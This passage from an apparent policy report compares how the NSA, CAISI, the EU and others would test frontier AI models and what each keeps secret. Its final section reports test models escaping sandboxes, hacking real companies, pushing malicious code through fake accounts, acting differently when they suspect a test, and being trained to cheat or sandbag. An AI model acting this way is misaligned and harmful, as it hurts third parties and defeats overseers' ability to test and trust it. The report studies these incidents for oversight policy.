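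The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. No outside expert can catch a mistake. If the benchmarks missed an important hacking skill, the NSA would probably miss it in every model it tested.

The order is less clear than this objection suggests. It requires three departments to develop the benchmarks together and leaves "such a determination" to the NSA director, which could mean choosing the threshold or deciding whether a particular model exceeds it. On either reading, the NSA helps write the test and makes the final decision on the result.

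The federation proposes that the Pentagon bring in outside assessors from federally funded research and development centers. These centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, do long-term technical work for the government. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. They already have secure buildings and staff who know cybersecurity. Federal officials would still make the final decision. The government approves cloud computing services in a similar way, with outside assessors checking a product before an agency authorizes it.

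The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. Early access to a model that finds thousands of software flaws could be very valuable to a bank or power company. Currently, a company the government turns down has no standard to point to.

These assessors would be independent of the developers but not of the Pentagon, which sponsors the centers that the federation names. They could tell the NSA that a benchmark was badly designed, but they would be in a weaker position to tell their main customer that it had judged a model too leniently because it wanted to use it. The extra step would also take up some of the 30 days, though the federation thinks the extra time is manageable because the centers already work for the Pentagon.

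There is still a good case for the NSA's role. Its staff know how skilled attackers break into networks, including techniques that criminals could learn if a public benchmark described them. The Commerce Department's computer security experts conceded in the 1980s that the NSA had skills they lacked. Secret questions are also harder to cheat on. A developer that has seen a test can train its model on similar problems to get a higher score without making it much better at real attacks, or train it to do badly on purpose.

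Jake Taylor, who set up CAISI at NIST and now runs an AI company, wants the opposite. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) argues for public, standardized safety benchmarks that people can interpret. Anyone could then repeat a test and dispute the result, as outside researchers did with the NSA's random number generator. But public questions would soon stop being a reliable test. A testing platform that NIST announced in July may offer a compromise, since it uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas, according to Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. The threat of cheating is a reason to keep the questions secret, but an agency can still explain its methods.

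### What CAISI tests

CAISI has renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none. Testers can then see what someone could do with a model after stealing it or finding a good jailbreak.

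The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and staff from the NSA and other agencies can take part through the TRAINS task force. Commerce could therefore be the owner and still use military experts. The larger difference is that CAISI's testers also examine biology and chemistry, while the order's benchmarks cover only cyber capability.

CAISI also tests foreign models, often without needing the developer's help. In September 2025 it published a comparison of American models with those from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were given. CAISI had a political reason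 to publish results favorable to American companies, but it ran the same tests on both sets of models, which makes the comparison more useful than either score alone.

CAISI measures what a model can do and tells the developer what it found, hoping this leads to what NIST calls "voluntary product improvements." It doesn't pass or fail the model, which may be why companies are willing to hand over versions without safeguards. If CAISI could block a release, a company's lawyers would want to know exactly how the testers planned to use each result before giving them access.

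### CAISI's budget and Britain's

Like CAISI, Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release and lacks power over developers. ABC News put the British institute's budget at about eight times CAISI's, while Transformer put it at almost six times.

The AI Security Institute says it receives £66 million a year, or about $89 million at October 2026 exchange rates. That is about nine times CAISI's regular $10 million. CAISI also has a technology fund loan worth another $10 million over two years, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. If half of the loan is added to CAISI's regular funding, the British budget is about six times as large. The sixfold ratio is better for comparing what the two could spend in 2026, and the ninefold ratio is better for comparing what they can count on once the loan runs out.

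The president requested $27 million in his 2027 budget. IFP estimates that a basic version of CAISI would need $26 million a year, and that doing everything the administration assigned it in the AI Action Plan would take up to $84 million. The $84 million figure is close to the British institute's budget, but that doesn't confirm the estimate, because IFP based it partly on the British institute's staffing.

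Congress has also been unsure how much money CAISI needs. FedScoop reported that Representative Jay Obernolte offered an amendment to raise the center's funding to $100 million, then withdrew it because he thought nobody could yet know exactly what the center would need. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the amendment.

The gap in staff is smaller but still large. The British institute has more than 100 technical staff, and Transformer reported that the institute had more than three times as many staff in total as CAISI. The institute also gets priority use of publicly funded supercomputers, which helps because testing an AI agent properly can require running it many times on a long task. In October the government promised it another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The effect on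 its annual budget depends on how many years the money has to last.

The official test counts are very weak evidence of which institute understands the models better. DSIT (2026), the British science department, said its institute had tested more than 30 advanced models, while CAISI reported more than 40 evaluations. CAISI could have run several evaluations on one model, and either institute could count a quick check the same as a month of work.

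### What did the tests change?

A better measure is whether a developer changed anything afterwards. Transformer looked at the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable. Both companies credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities but did not credit CAISI with finding any.

That is a real difference, though it covers only a few releases. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which could use websites on a person's behalf. Combined with another known weakness, the flaws could have let an attacker take over the session and impersonate the user on sites where the user had logged in. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. So CAISI has improved products when a developer acted on its findings. It may also have helped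 end the Fable shutdown in June, since it checked Anthropic's new safeguards before Commerce lifted its controls.

The British institute's record has limits too. A minister told the House of Lords that it was one of a few organizations with access to both Mythos and Fable before release, and that this had served to "identify risks in advance," according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Amazon's researchers still found a way around Fable's safeguards within days of its release. The institute may have missed the weakness, or reported something similar that Anthropic judged acceptable. Either way, its testing did not prevent the shutdown for Anthropic's customers, even with six times the money.

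The British testers have had more success inside their own government. In July ministers said the institute would join the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, Computer Weekly reported. On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham read to a committee of MPs from a letter the institute had sent him the day before, which warned that companies were using AI to build their next models (Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). The institute also said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

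CAISI's acting director would be unlikely to get the same hearing in Washington in 2026. But even a prime minister's attention doesn't oblige a company to change a model. In October, Britain was still considering how serious AI incidents and near misses should be reported, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

### Europe's compulsory tests

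The AI Act instead makes the developer responsible for testing. The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will. It must then evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. A developer can argue that its model is safe enough to be exempt from these duties, but the Commission decides.

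The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them followed on August 2, 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The Commission can demand documents. If those aren't enough, it can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the model and its source code. It can order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's sale or withdraw it from the market. The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $40 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.2 billion.

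No American agency has anything like these powers over frontier AI. The powers don't amount to licensing, though, because a developer can sell a model in Europe without prior approval.

The Commission also leaves much of the standard to the companies. Most leading American developers, but not Meta, signed the safety chapter of the Commission's July 2025 code of practice. The code gives them a recognized way to show that they are following the law. It lists four risks they must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of human control. But each developer sets its own criteria for how much of each risk is acceptable. It must also bring in outside evaluators, unless it can show that the model is similar to one already proven safe or that it could not find anyone qualified.

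This approach is partly reasonable, because when the code was written, nobody knew how to state in law how much help with a virus is too much, and a number fixed in 2025 might have been useless a year later. But a company under pressure to release may write criteria its model can meet. The Commission can reject them, but only if its staff understand the model well enough to argue with the people who built it.

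The law also generally doesn't apply to research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. The models that broke into Hugging Face escaped from a test environment, so after a similar accident in Europe, lawyers could dispute whether the law applied.

### Compulsory testing in the Energy Department

The closest American proposal is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced in September 2025. Congress has not passed it. The bill would set up a testing program in the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European threshold. Developers would have to take part and give the department whatever it asked for, including a model's code, weights and training data. A company that released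 a model without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

Here government staff would run the tests, and outside experts would also attack the models. They would test for loss of control and for ways an enemy could use a model as a weapon, which covers much more than the order's cyber benchmarks.

The bill makes the test compulsory but does not require a model to pass, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model that did badly. Within about a year, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight based on what it had learned from the tests, and Congress could add a pass mark then. Hawley and Blumenthal can argue that a government should find out what the models do before it decides what to forbid. But a dangerous model might arrive during that year.

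The Energy Department's laboratories have the secure buildings, supercomputers and weapons scientists that CAISI has to borrow. But the department also works with AI companies and wants American scientists to use their products. Having the department run compulsory AI tests could recreate the Atomic Energy Commission's conflict between promoting a technology and regulating it.

### How the FAA came to rely on Boeing

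A regulator can have every power in the European law and still know too little. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and no airline could have flown it without that approval. Two of the planes crashed within five months of each other, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

Software called MCAS helped cause both crashes. The MAX had larger engines than older 737s, mounted farther forward, and in some conditions they tended to push its nose up. MCAS automatically pushed the nose back down. It relied on a single sensor, so when that sensor failed, the software repeatedly forced the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

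The FAA had long allowed manufacturers' employees to do much of its certification work. Boeing paid the employees who were supposed to represent the FAA when they checked the company's designs. During development Boeing made MCAS much more powerful, letting it move the tail surface 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. An international panel of aviation regulators found in 2019 that the FAA had not been fully aware of how the software worked. Boeing later admitted in a settlement with the Justice Department that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decided what training airline pilots would need.

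The House Transportation Committee's 2020 report on the crashes cites a 2016 company survey of employees who checked Boeing's work. Of those who answered, 39 percent said they perceived potential "undue pressure," and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it.

The FAA also had trouble acting on bad news from its own staff. After the first crash, they estimated that without a fix the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency warned pilots and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

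The FAA could not simply have done all the work itself. Its acting head told the Senate in 2019 that doing so would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. American airlines had also built a remarkable safety record while the FAA delegated work to manufacturers. In 2020 Congress kept delegation but gave the FAA the power to approve the company employees who act on the agency's behalf, and made it illegal for supervisors to interfere with them.

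An AI regulator would depend on developers even more than the FAA depended on Boeing. Aircraft engineers can find work at airlines, universities and rival manufacturers, whereas a large share of the people who understand a frontier model well work for the company that built it. A new model also arrives every few months, while the MAX took more than five years from launch to certification. The FAA made a bigger mistake by keeping too few people who could tell when Boeing's answers were incomplete than by using Boeing's staff. CAISI is one of the few American offices with people who can make that judgment about AI, so a new regulator might have to start by hiring them away.

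### An illustration: one model in three systems

Heron is a hypothetical AI model that an American company has finished and plans to release in six weeks. It finds software flaws faster than any earlier model. Its safeguards usually stop it from explaining how to make a virus more contagious, but a patient user can get around them.

Under Executive Order 14409, the company asks the government about Heron, which scores well above the threshold on the classified benchmarks. The NSA director declares it a covered frontier model. Government staff use it for 30 days, find a way to make it write attack code, and tell the company. The company fixes the problem, gives Heron to a group of banks and utilities, and releases it on schedule. Nobody has tested Heron on biological viruses, because the order's benchmarks are about hacking.

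CAISI would be more likely to find the problem with viruses. It gets a copy of Heron without safeguards, and biologists from the Energy Department's laboratories quickly see how much information the model can provide. Another tester then gets similar answers from the normal version. CAISI reports both results to the company, which can spend a month improving its filters or release Heron anyway if it decides that the answers add little to what is in textbooks. If the Commerce Secretary were alarmed enough, he could try another export control letter, but it would cover foreigners and not an American user with the same question.

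In Europe the company has already written down how much biological help it considers unacceptable. Its own staff and an outside evaluator test Heron and place it just below that level. The company sends the Commission its report and puts the model on sale the same day. A few weeks later, a biologist working for the Commission reads the report and thinks the level is far too high. While Europeans keep using the model, the Commission demands the test records, then access to Heron, and eventually orders stronger safeguards. The company has to comply or risk a large fine.

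If the company instead refuses to show Heron to anyone, it breaks no rule under the order or CAISI's voluntary system. The Energy Department bill would bar Heron's release in the United States. The Commission could fine the company and take Heron off the European market, unless the company had chosen not to sell it there.

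## What would each owner keep secret?

In September 2025, CAISI described how it had tested DeepSeek's models and published their scores next to those of American models. By August 2026, CAISI had stopped publishing such reports, and the White House was showing the rules of its new testing process only to selected companies. An agency's legal powers partly explain what it keeps secret, but the law did not dictate either of these decisions.

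### Where the power to keep secrets comes from

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. The agency can refuse only under one of nine exemptions, and it generally must release any part of a record it can separate from the exempt parts.

Under general rules President Obama set in a 2009 executive order, defense and intelligence agencies can classify information if its release would damage national security. To read a classified test result, a person needs a security clearance, a signed secrecy agreement and a work reason to see it. Officials may not classify something just to hide a mistake or avoid embarrassment, though outsiders can rarely check. The rules apply only to information that the government owns, produces or controls, so a developer could normally still publish tests it ran itself. The rule on restricted data about atomic energy doesn't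 have this limit. A 1959 law also lets the NSA withhold even unclassified information about its activities.

The Commerce Department mostly protects company secrets. Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who reveals one without legal authority can go to prison for up to a year. FOIA also exempts company secrets from release, and the Supreme Court broadened that exemption in 2019 by ruling that the government need not show that release would cause a company substantial competitive harm. CAISI also signs confidentiality agreements with developers because its testers see unreleased models.

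Export controls bring stronger secrecy because a 2018 law protects much of the information Commerce collects in licensing exports and enforcing the rules from disclosure. FOIA Advisor describes a court ruling that an agency had properly used this law to withhold records and did not have to release the harmless parts of records the law covers. Courts don't always agree on which laws justify withholding, and the Department of Justice's list of such laws marks the disputed ones.

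A regulator has to protect company secrets too, but it usually has to publish its reasons. When a federal agency makes a binding rule, it normally publishes a draft, takes comments and explains its decision. The Food and Drug Administration must also post its reviews of a newly approved drug, with trade secrets removed, and include a summary of any serious disagreements among its reviewers. An AI regulator with the same duty would have to explain why it approved a model.

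Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the NSA's classified benchmarking with the AI Act's public criteria for classifying systems. But companies that sign the EU's code of practice send their full safety reports to the European Commission in confidence. They promise to publish summaries only where the public needs them to assess or reduce the risks.

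If control moves to the president's staff, the public may see even less. FOIA covers some White House offices, including the National Cyber Director's, but courts have ruled that it does not cover the president's closest advisers. Records of a decision by the chief of staff would generally stay closed until at least five years after the president left office.

### CAISI stops publishing

In June 2026, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do, according to several people familiar with the matter cited by *The Wall Street Journal* (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). A month earlier, officials had taken down CAISI's announcement of new testing agreements. Visitors to the page got an error message and were later redirected to the center's website, according to ARY News' *Microsoft,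 Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*.

The administration does not seem to have explained the halt publicly. ABC News reported that Congress began asking about it in August. In November, when CAISI still wasn't publishing, the Associated Press sent the White House specific questions about the center and got a statement about Trump's new task force and American leadership instead.

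None of the secrecy laws required the halt. CAISI had published assessments under the same trade secret rules, and anyone could download the DeepSeek models it had compared. The president had just given the NSA its classified test, which suggests that officials had come to see capability results as a security matter. Someone may also not have wanted a Commerce office making news about AI risks.

Some of CAISI's work has since reached the public through companies. Scale AI published the DualChem results, and Anthropic reported CAISI's favorable view of Fable's new safeguards. But a developer has little reason to quote a finding about a problem it hasn't fixed. Congress could reduce this dependence on companies by requiring CAISI to publish its reports, which an official could not then stop with a private instruction.

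### The framework that only companies could read

Officials completed the testing framework, a seven-page Word document, by August 1. On August 3, a White House official told Axios that just because something is unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day, officials went over the framework with a group of companies that included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026), while companies that weren't invited had to guess what was in it.

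Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, filed a FOIA request on August 7 and sued on September 1. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) collects the details that leaked to reporters. During the 30-day review, the government would keep a covered model in a high-security environment and log everyone's access to it. Even the developer's employees would face limits on using it. The group argued that Executive Order 14409 classifies only the benchmarking, so the order was no reason to hide the rules on government access and trusted partners.

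The government first responded to Protect Democracy's request with 132 pages. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus (2026) wrote that the framework had been revealed only "very partly." Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides.

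The government gave reasons this time. It said disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and cited a 2015 law that protects information companies share about cyber threats. Another 28 records, mostly emails telling AI labs which trusted partners could have early access, drew on the companies' confidential customer lists. The last record was a draft executive order from May 24. The government offered it as its document on the framework's legal authority and withheld it as internal legal advice.

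The national security claim seems inconsistent with what the official told Axios in August. The exemption covers only properly classified information, and the official had talked as if the framework was unclassified. Someone may have classified it later, or the document may contain part of the secret threshold. A judge could settle the question, but Bot Mutiny had found no ruling by early November, and the framework was still secret.

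### The case for secrecy

Publishing a test result can help an attacker. If testers report that one model gives unusually good advice on growing a virus, a terrorist who reads even a one-line summary learns which model to use. If the report also describes the jailbreak, he learns how to get the advice. Security researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software usually wait for a fix before they publish, but a weakness in an AI model may never have a complete fix.

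Test results can also reveal what the government is able to detect. Foreign intelligence services could study the NSA's benchmarks to learn which hacking techniques the agency knows about and which it has missed. A developer that knew the exact threshold for the 30-day review could train a model to score just below it and skip the review. Even a list of trusted partners would show thieves which banks and utilities have early access to a powerful hacking tool.

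Under a voluntary system, companies might also stop cooperating if the agency published its results. Developers give CAISI models with the safeguards removed because they trust it to be careful with what it learns. A company about to release a product could lose customers over a preliminary score that turns out to be wrong, and it could avoid that risk by not sending the model. The government would then know less, and the public would know no more. A regulator that can demand access is less likely to lose it by publishing, though companies might still tell it only what the law requires.

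These are strong reasons to protect test questions, working attacks and exact thresholds, but much weaker reasons to hide the whole framework. An attacker gains little from knowing how a hospital applies to become a trusted partner or who approves the application. The security arrangements for holding a model might be useful to a spy, but officials could black out those lines.

### What secrecy costs

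Mistakes last longer when outsiders can't check the work the way researchers could check Dual_EC_DRBG. A public test could also have settled part of the June dispute over Fable. CAISI could have checked Anthropic's claim about weaker models by running the same requests on several of them and publishing the scores without the requests.

Without government results, the public has to rely on the companies, which have reasons both to exaggerate and to hide things. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) quotes Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, as saying that frontier labs have good reasons to raise alarms but also "economic incentives to trumpet their capabilities." He thought this made it more important for the government to be able to test models itself.

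Developers also miss the chance to learn from one another's failures. If testers find that a common type of filter fails against certain requests, every company using a similar one needs to know. Private feedback reaches only the company whose model was tested. Officials could quietly warn other companies taking part in the testing, but a start-up that wasn't taking part would not hear about the problem.

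Allies face a similar problem. Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). A defense owner could share classified results with British intelligence, which already exchanges secrets with the NSA. But Britain's AI testers work outside the intelligence agencies, and most countries where people use American models have no such arrangement.

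Lawmakers and voters can't judge a process they can't see. Protect Democracy told the court that California's legislature faced end-of-session votes on AI standards without having seen the federal framework. Aya Ibrahim, a senior fellow at the AI Now Institute, said in the institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* that if companies were building or testing potentially harmful capabilities, "we wouldn't know." Much the same is true of checkpoint tests that TSA labels sensitive security information.

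Secrecy also makes it hard to rule out favoritism in the choice of trusted partners. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) accuses the administration of retaliating against AI companies in the past. Protect Democracy is suing the government, so it has a reason to put the accusation strongly. But if officials chose trusted partners fairly, the easiest way to answer it would be to publish the criteria.

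### How aviation shares its failures

Aviation also handles trade secrets, frightened witnesses and companies that could lose billions of dollars, but it publishes far more about what went wrong.

After a plane crash, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates with help from the airline and the manufacturer, whose engineers know the aircraft best. The board's staff stay in charge. The companies can't use lawyers as their representatives, and they need the board's permission to release information about the investigation. The board then opens a public file of factual reports and publishes the probable cause with its recommendations. The FAA has to respond to those recommendations but doesn't have to adopt them.

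The board can publish relevant parts of a transcript of what the pilots said, but not the cockpit voice recording. Lawyers suing for damages can't use the board's accident report as evidence, so companies have one less reason to fight over its wording.

Foreign governments also take part. Under international rules, the country where a plane crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries where the plane was designed and built can send representatives. American investigators joined the inquiries into both 737 MAX crashes under these rules.

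Near misses need a different system, because often only the people involved know about them. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the TWA crew.

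The FAA started a confidential reporting program in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports in 1976. Its analysts remove identifying details, put many of the reports in a public database and send alerts about urgent hazards. The FAA can't use a report to punish the person who filed it. It also generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within 10 days. Accidents and crimes don't get this protection.

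NASA has received more than two million reports. They are useful for finding hazards but a poor measure of how common those hazards are, because people choose whether to file.

An AI version would be harder to run. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a few frontier developers, so removing a company's name might not hide which company it was. Individual employees would be easier to protect. Reports would also be riskier to publish than aviation reports about, say, a confusing landing chart, because a description of a new jailbreak might help someone attack a hospital. Investigators would also need the right to enter a company without an invitation, as the safety board can with airlines. METR could examine the Hugging Face break-in because OpenAI invited it.

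NASA's experience suggests that the office that collects the reports should not also punish people. CAISI has no power to penalize developers, so it might hear more from their staff than a regulator would. CAISI would still need a law that protects the reports and requires it to publish the lessons.

### Which parts of a test could the public see?

CAISI has already shown that a tester can publish useful results without revealing a new, working attack. Its DeepSeek comparison reported how well models resisted a jailbreak that was already common, and the flaws it found in ChatGPT Agent became public after OpenAI had fixed them.

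| Part of the test | Could the agency publish it? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Which version it tested, for how long and with what access | Yes, once the model is out | Publishing earlier could reveal a company's plans |
| General methods | Yes | Too much detail helps developers train for the test |
| Summary results | Usually | A ranking for biology or chemistry could guide an attacker |
| What happened in an incident | Yes, after urgent repairs | The account may expose a victim's systems or a company's secrets |
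| Test questions and exact thresholds | Only retired examples | A developer could aim for a score just below the limit |
| Working jailbreaks and attack code | Rarely | Other models may have the same weakness |

The first row matters more than it may seem to, because a report of "no serious problems" means little if the testers had only two days and never saw the model without its safeguards. Readers also need to know what the testers did not check, such as biological risks, which the order's cyber test does not cover.

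Summary results on biology and chemistry are the hardest to handle. An agency could report only whether a model's safeguards met a stated standard, without ranking the models. The public and attackers would both learn less. Publishing a model's hacking score may do little harm once defenders have had time to use the model.

Keeping a weakness secret until it is fixed makes sense only if the developer is going to fix it. Some software researchers give a company 90 days to fix a flaw, then publish the details whether or not it has done so. An AI tester probably shouldn't publish a working jailbreak on a deadline, but it could announce that a serious weakness remains, what kind of harm could result and how long the developer has known.

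A defense owner could publish much of this too, but its staff would have less reason to. Officials can lose a clearance or go to prison for releasing too much classified information, but they are rarely punished for withholding too much. A legal deadline for an unclassified summary would give officials a reason to release one.

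## How would each owner define an alignment problem?

An agency with a legal deadline to publish a summary still has to decide what went wrong. In 2026, AI models being tested broke into the computers of companies unconnected to the tests. An official could classify those break-ins as cyberattacks, as badly built tests, or as cases of a model doing something nobody intended. Each description would be partly right but would lead to a different repair.

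### What the models did

After OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. On July 30 it reported three incidents, involving break-ins at three organizations. In August it found a fourth, from January. Horne (2026), in *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests*, notes that OpenAI's models exploited a software flaw to get out of their test environment, while Anthropic's had internet access by mistake.

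An outside company, Irregular, had built the exercises. Each model got a fictional scenario, a target machine and a hidden piece of data to retrieve by hacking. The instructions said the model was in a simulation without internet access but did not say which systems were off limits. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the filters that normally stop Claude from helping with cyberattacks.

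| Model | What it did | What it concluded about its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then got into a security company's database | It kept writing that everything was simulated |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared its fictional target's name, copied user data and deleted records | The company was real but was part of the exercise |
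| An internal research model | Broke into accounts belonging to unrelated third parties | It was on a full copy of the internet, until it realized its mistake and stopped |
| An early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in depth |

In July, Anthropic called the first three cases closer to operational failures because Claude kept referring to the real internet as a simulation. It took that back on September 9 in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It now thinks it relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

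Experiments on Mythos 5 supported the change. When researchers showed fresh copies of the model single pieces of evidence from the incident, without the preceding context, the copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. When researchers reran parts of the incident with clearer signs of a real network, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but usually continued. It stopped only when the evidence left no doubt.

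Anthropic concluded that its models were biased in their reasoning, interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing, and reckless, willing to keep working on the task even when that could cause harm. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise, worked together or hid what they did. Under later questioning, though, Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. METR's independent investigation is important because Anthropic was judging its own product. Anthropic agreed to give METR access to its records and employees.

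In a British test of the same model, the AI Security Institute turned on internet access deliberately, not through a configuration error. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN and *The Indian Express*.

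### Three records of one break-in

President Trump asked AI companies for "self-policing" in September but did not say what kind of problem they should police. Officials have put some of their priorities for frontier AI in writing, but we mostly have to infer from each agency's mission how it would record a case like Mythos 5.

A defense agency would probably record the incident as a breach by a system with dangerous hacking skills. That description fits two of the tasks the president has already assigned to defense agencies: measuring cyber capability, under Executive Order 14409, and helping companies with security, under his June memorandum on AI in national security. Their investigators would be good at tracing what the model had touched, warning the victims and checking whether a foreign service had taken advantage. They would have less reason to ask why the model attacked. Opus 4.7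 correctly identified its target as real but wrongly treated the attack as authorized. When Anthropic's researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A record of stolen data and exploited flaws would not include this evidence about why the model attacked.

Commerce would more likely record a fault in a product or in the test around it. CAISI's mission is to look for "demonstrable risks," and it might privately advise the developer to isolate the test properly and make the model better at recognizing a real network. Some security specialists took a similar view of the first case. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar called the Hugging Face breach more of a containment story than an attacker story.

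There are good reasons for that reading. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. But better isolation would not help a customer whose work requires giving an AI agent internet access. The British runs also show that a model can go too far when its internet access is intentional.

CAISI's staff could recognize problems outside their mission statement, as their British counterparts did. The UK's AI Security Institute can't regulate anyone either, but it titled its August account an incident report on "unsanctioned agent behaviour." Expert testers can name a problem that their legal duties don't mention if they are free to publish. CAISI has expert testers, but it has not been free to publish since June.

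A safety regulator would treat the break-in as a reportable failure and ask for a cause and a correction. The European code of practice gives some idea of the procedure. Companies that sign it promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model within five days of learning about it, and to follow up with a report on the root causes and their response. That second report would be useful here, because someone leaving the connection open doesn't explain why the model kept going.

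Legal definitions can still exempt a case from reporting. California's 2025 law on frontier AI counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, and no physical injuries have been reported from these break-ins. Europe's law mostly doesn't cover testing before a model goes on sale. A regulator that copied either rule might receive no report of the break-ins.

### Looking for a cause

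Even a report might not give a regulator the single cause it asked for. Anthropic searched its training records and found no single cause, but it did find a decision that probably contributed.

Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first version's training included some tasks blocked by a legitimate obstacle, and rewarded the model only for accepting failure and leaving the obstacle alone. The second version's training left out those tasks and also penalized unnecessary clarifying questions. The second version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the range of variation Anthropic had seen before. Employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now says leaving out the tasks was a mistake.

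In a follow-up experiment, researchers gave a copy of the model from midway through training a wider set of these exercises. Its average score fell from about 5.2 to 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased reasoning. The released Mythos 5 scored 4.1. The comparison used only 12 scenarios, and another AI model did the scoring, but the result suggests that a developer could reduce the bias by widening the set of exercises.

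An agency would learn this only if it asked about training. A company filling in a form could truthfully write only "configuration error", and a regulator as short of experts as the FAA was with the 737 MAX might accept the answer.

### Why a hacking test is not enough

Two models with similar scores on the NSA's hacking benchmarks may behave very differently.

Anthropic built a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack to test this sort of difference. It kept the technical steps easy so that the result would depend on whether a model was willing to take them. Eight ordinary Claude models, including Opus 4.8, never attacked. A variant of Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to cheat on its tasks attacked in 38 percent of runs. The two versions of Opus 4.8 presumably have similar skills, so an agency that tested only hacking ability would have little reason to treat them differently.

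Another simulation gave models an exercise that they could not solve within its limits. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as breaking into a third party's system, in 82 percent of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 33 percent. These rates probably overstate the danger in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior. The models also correctly identified the setting as fake, and the newer ones took harmful actions only after saying it was.

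That last detail makes behavior harder to test than ability. Anthropic and the British institute agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. XenoSpectrum reports that the two disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they noticed the test. A model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested would pass the test and still be dangerous.

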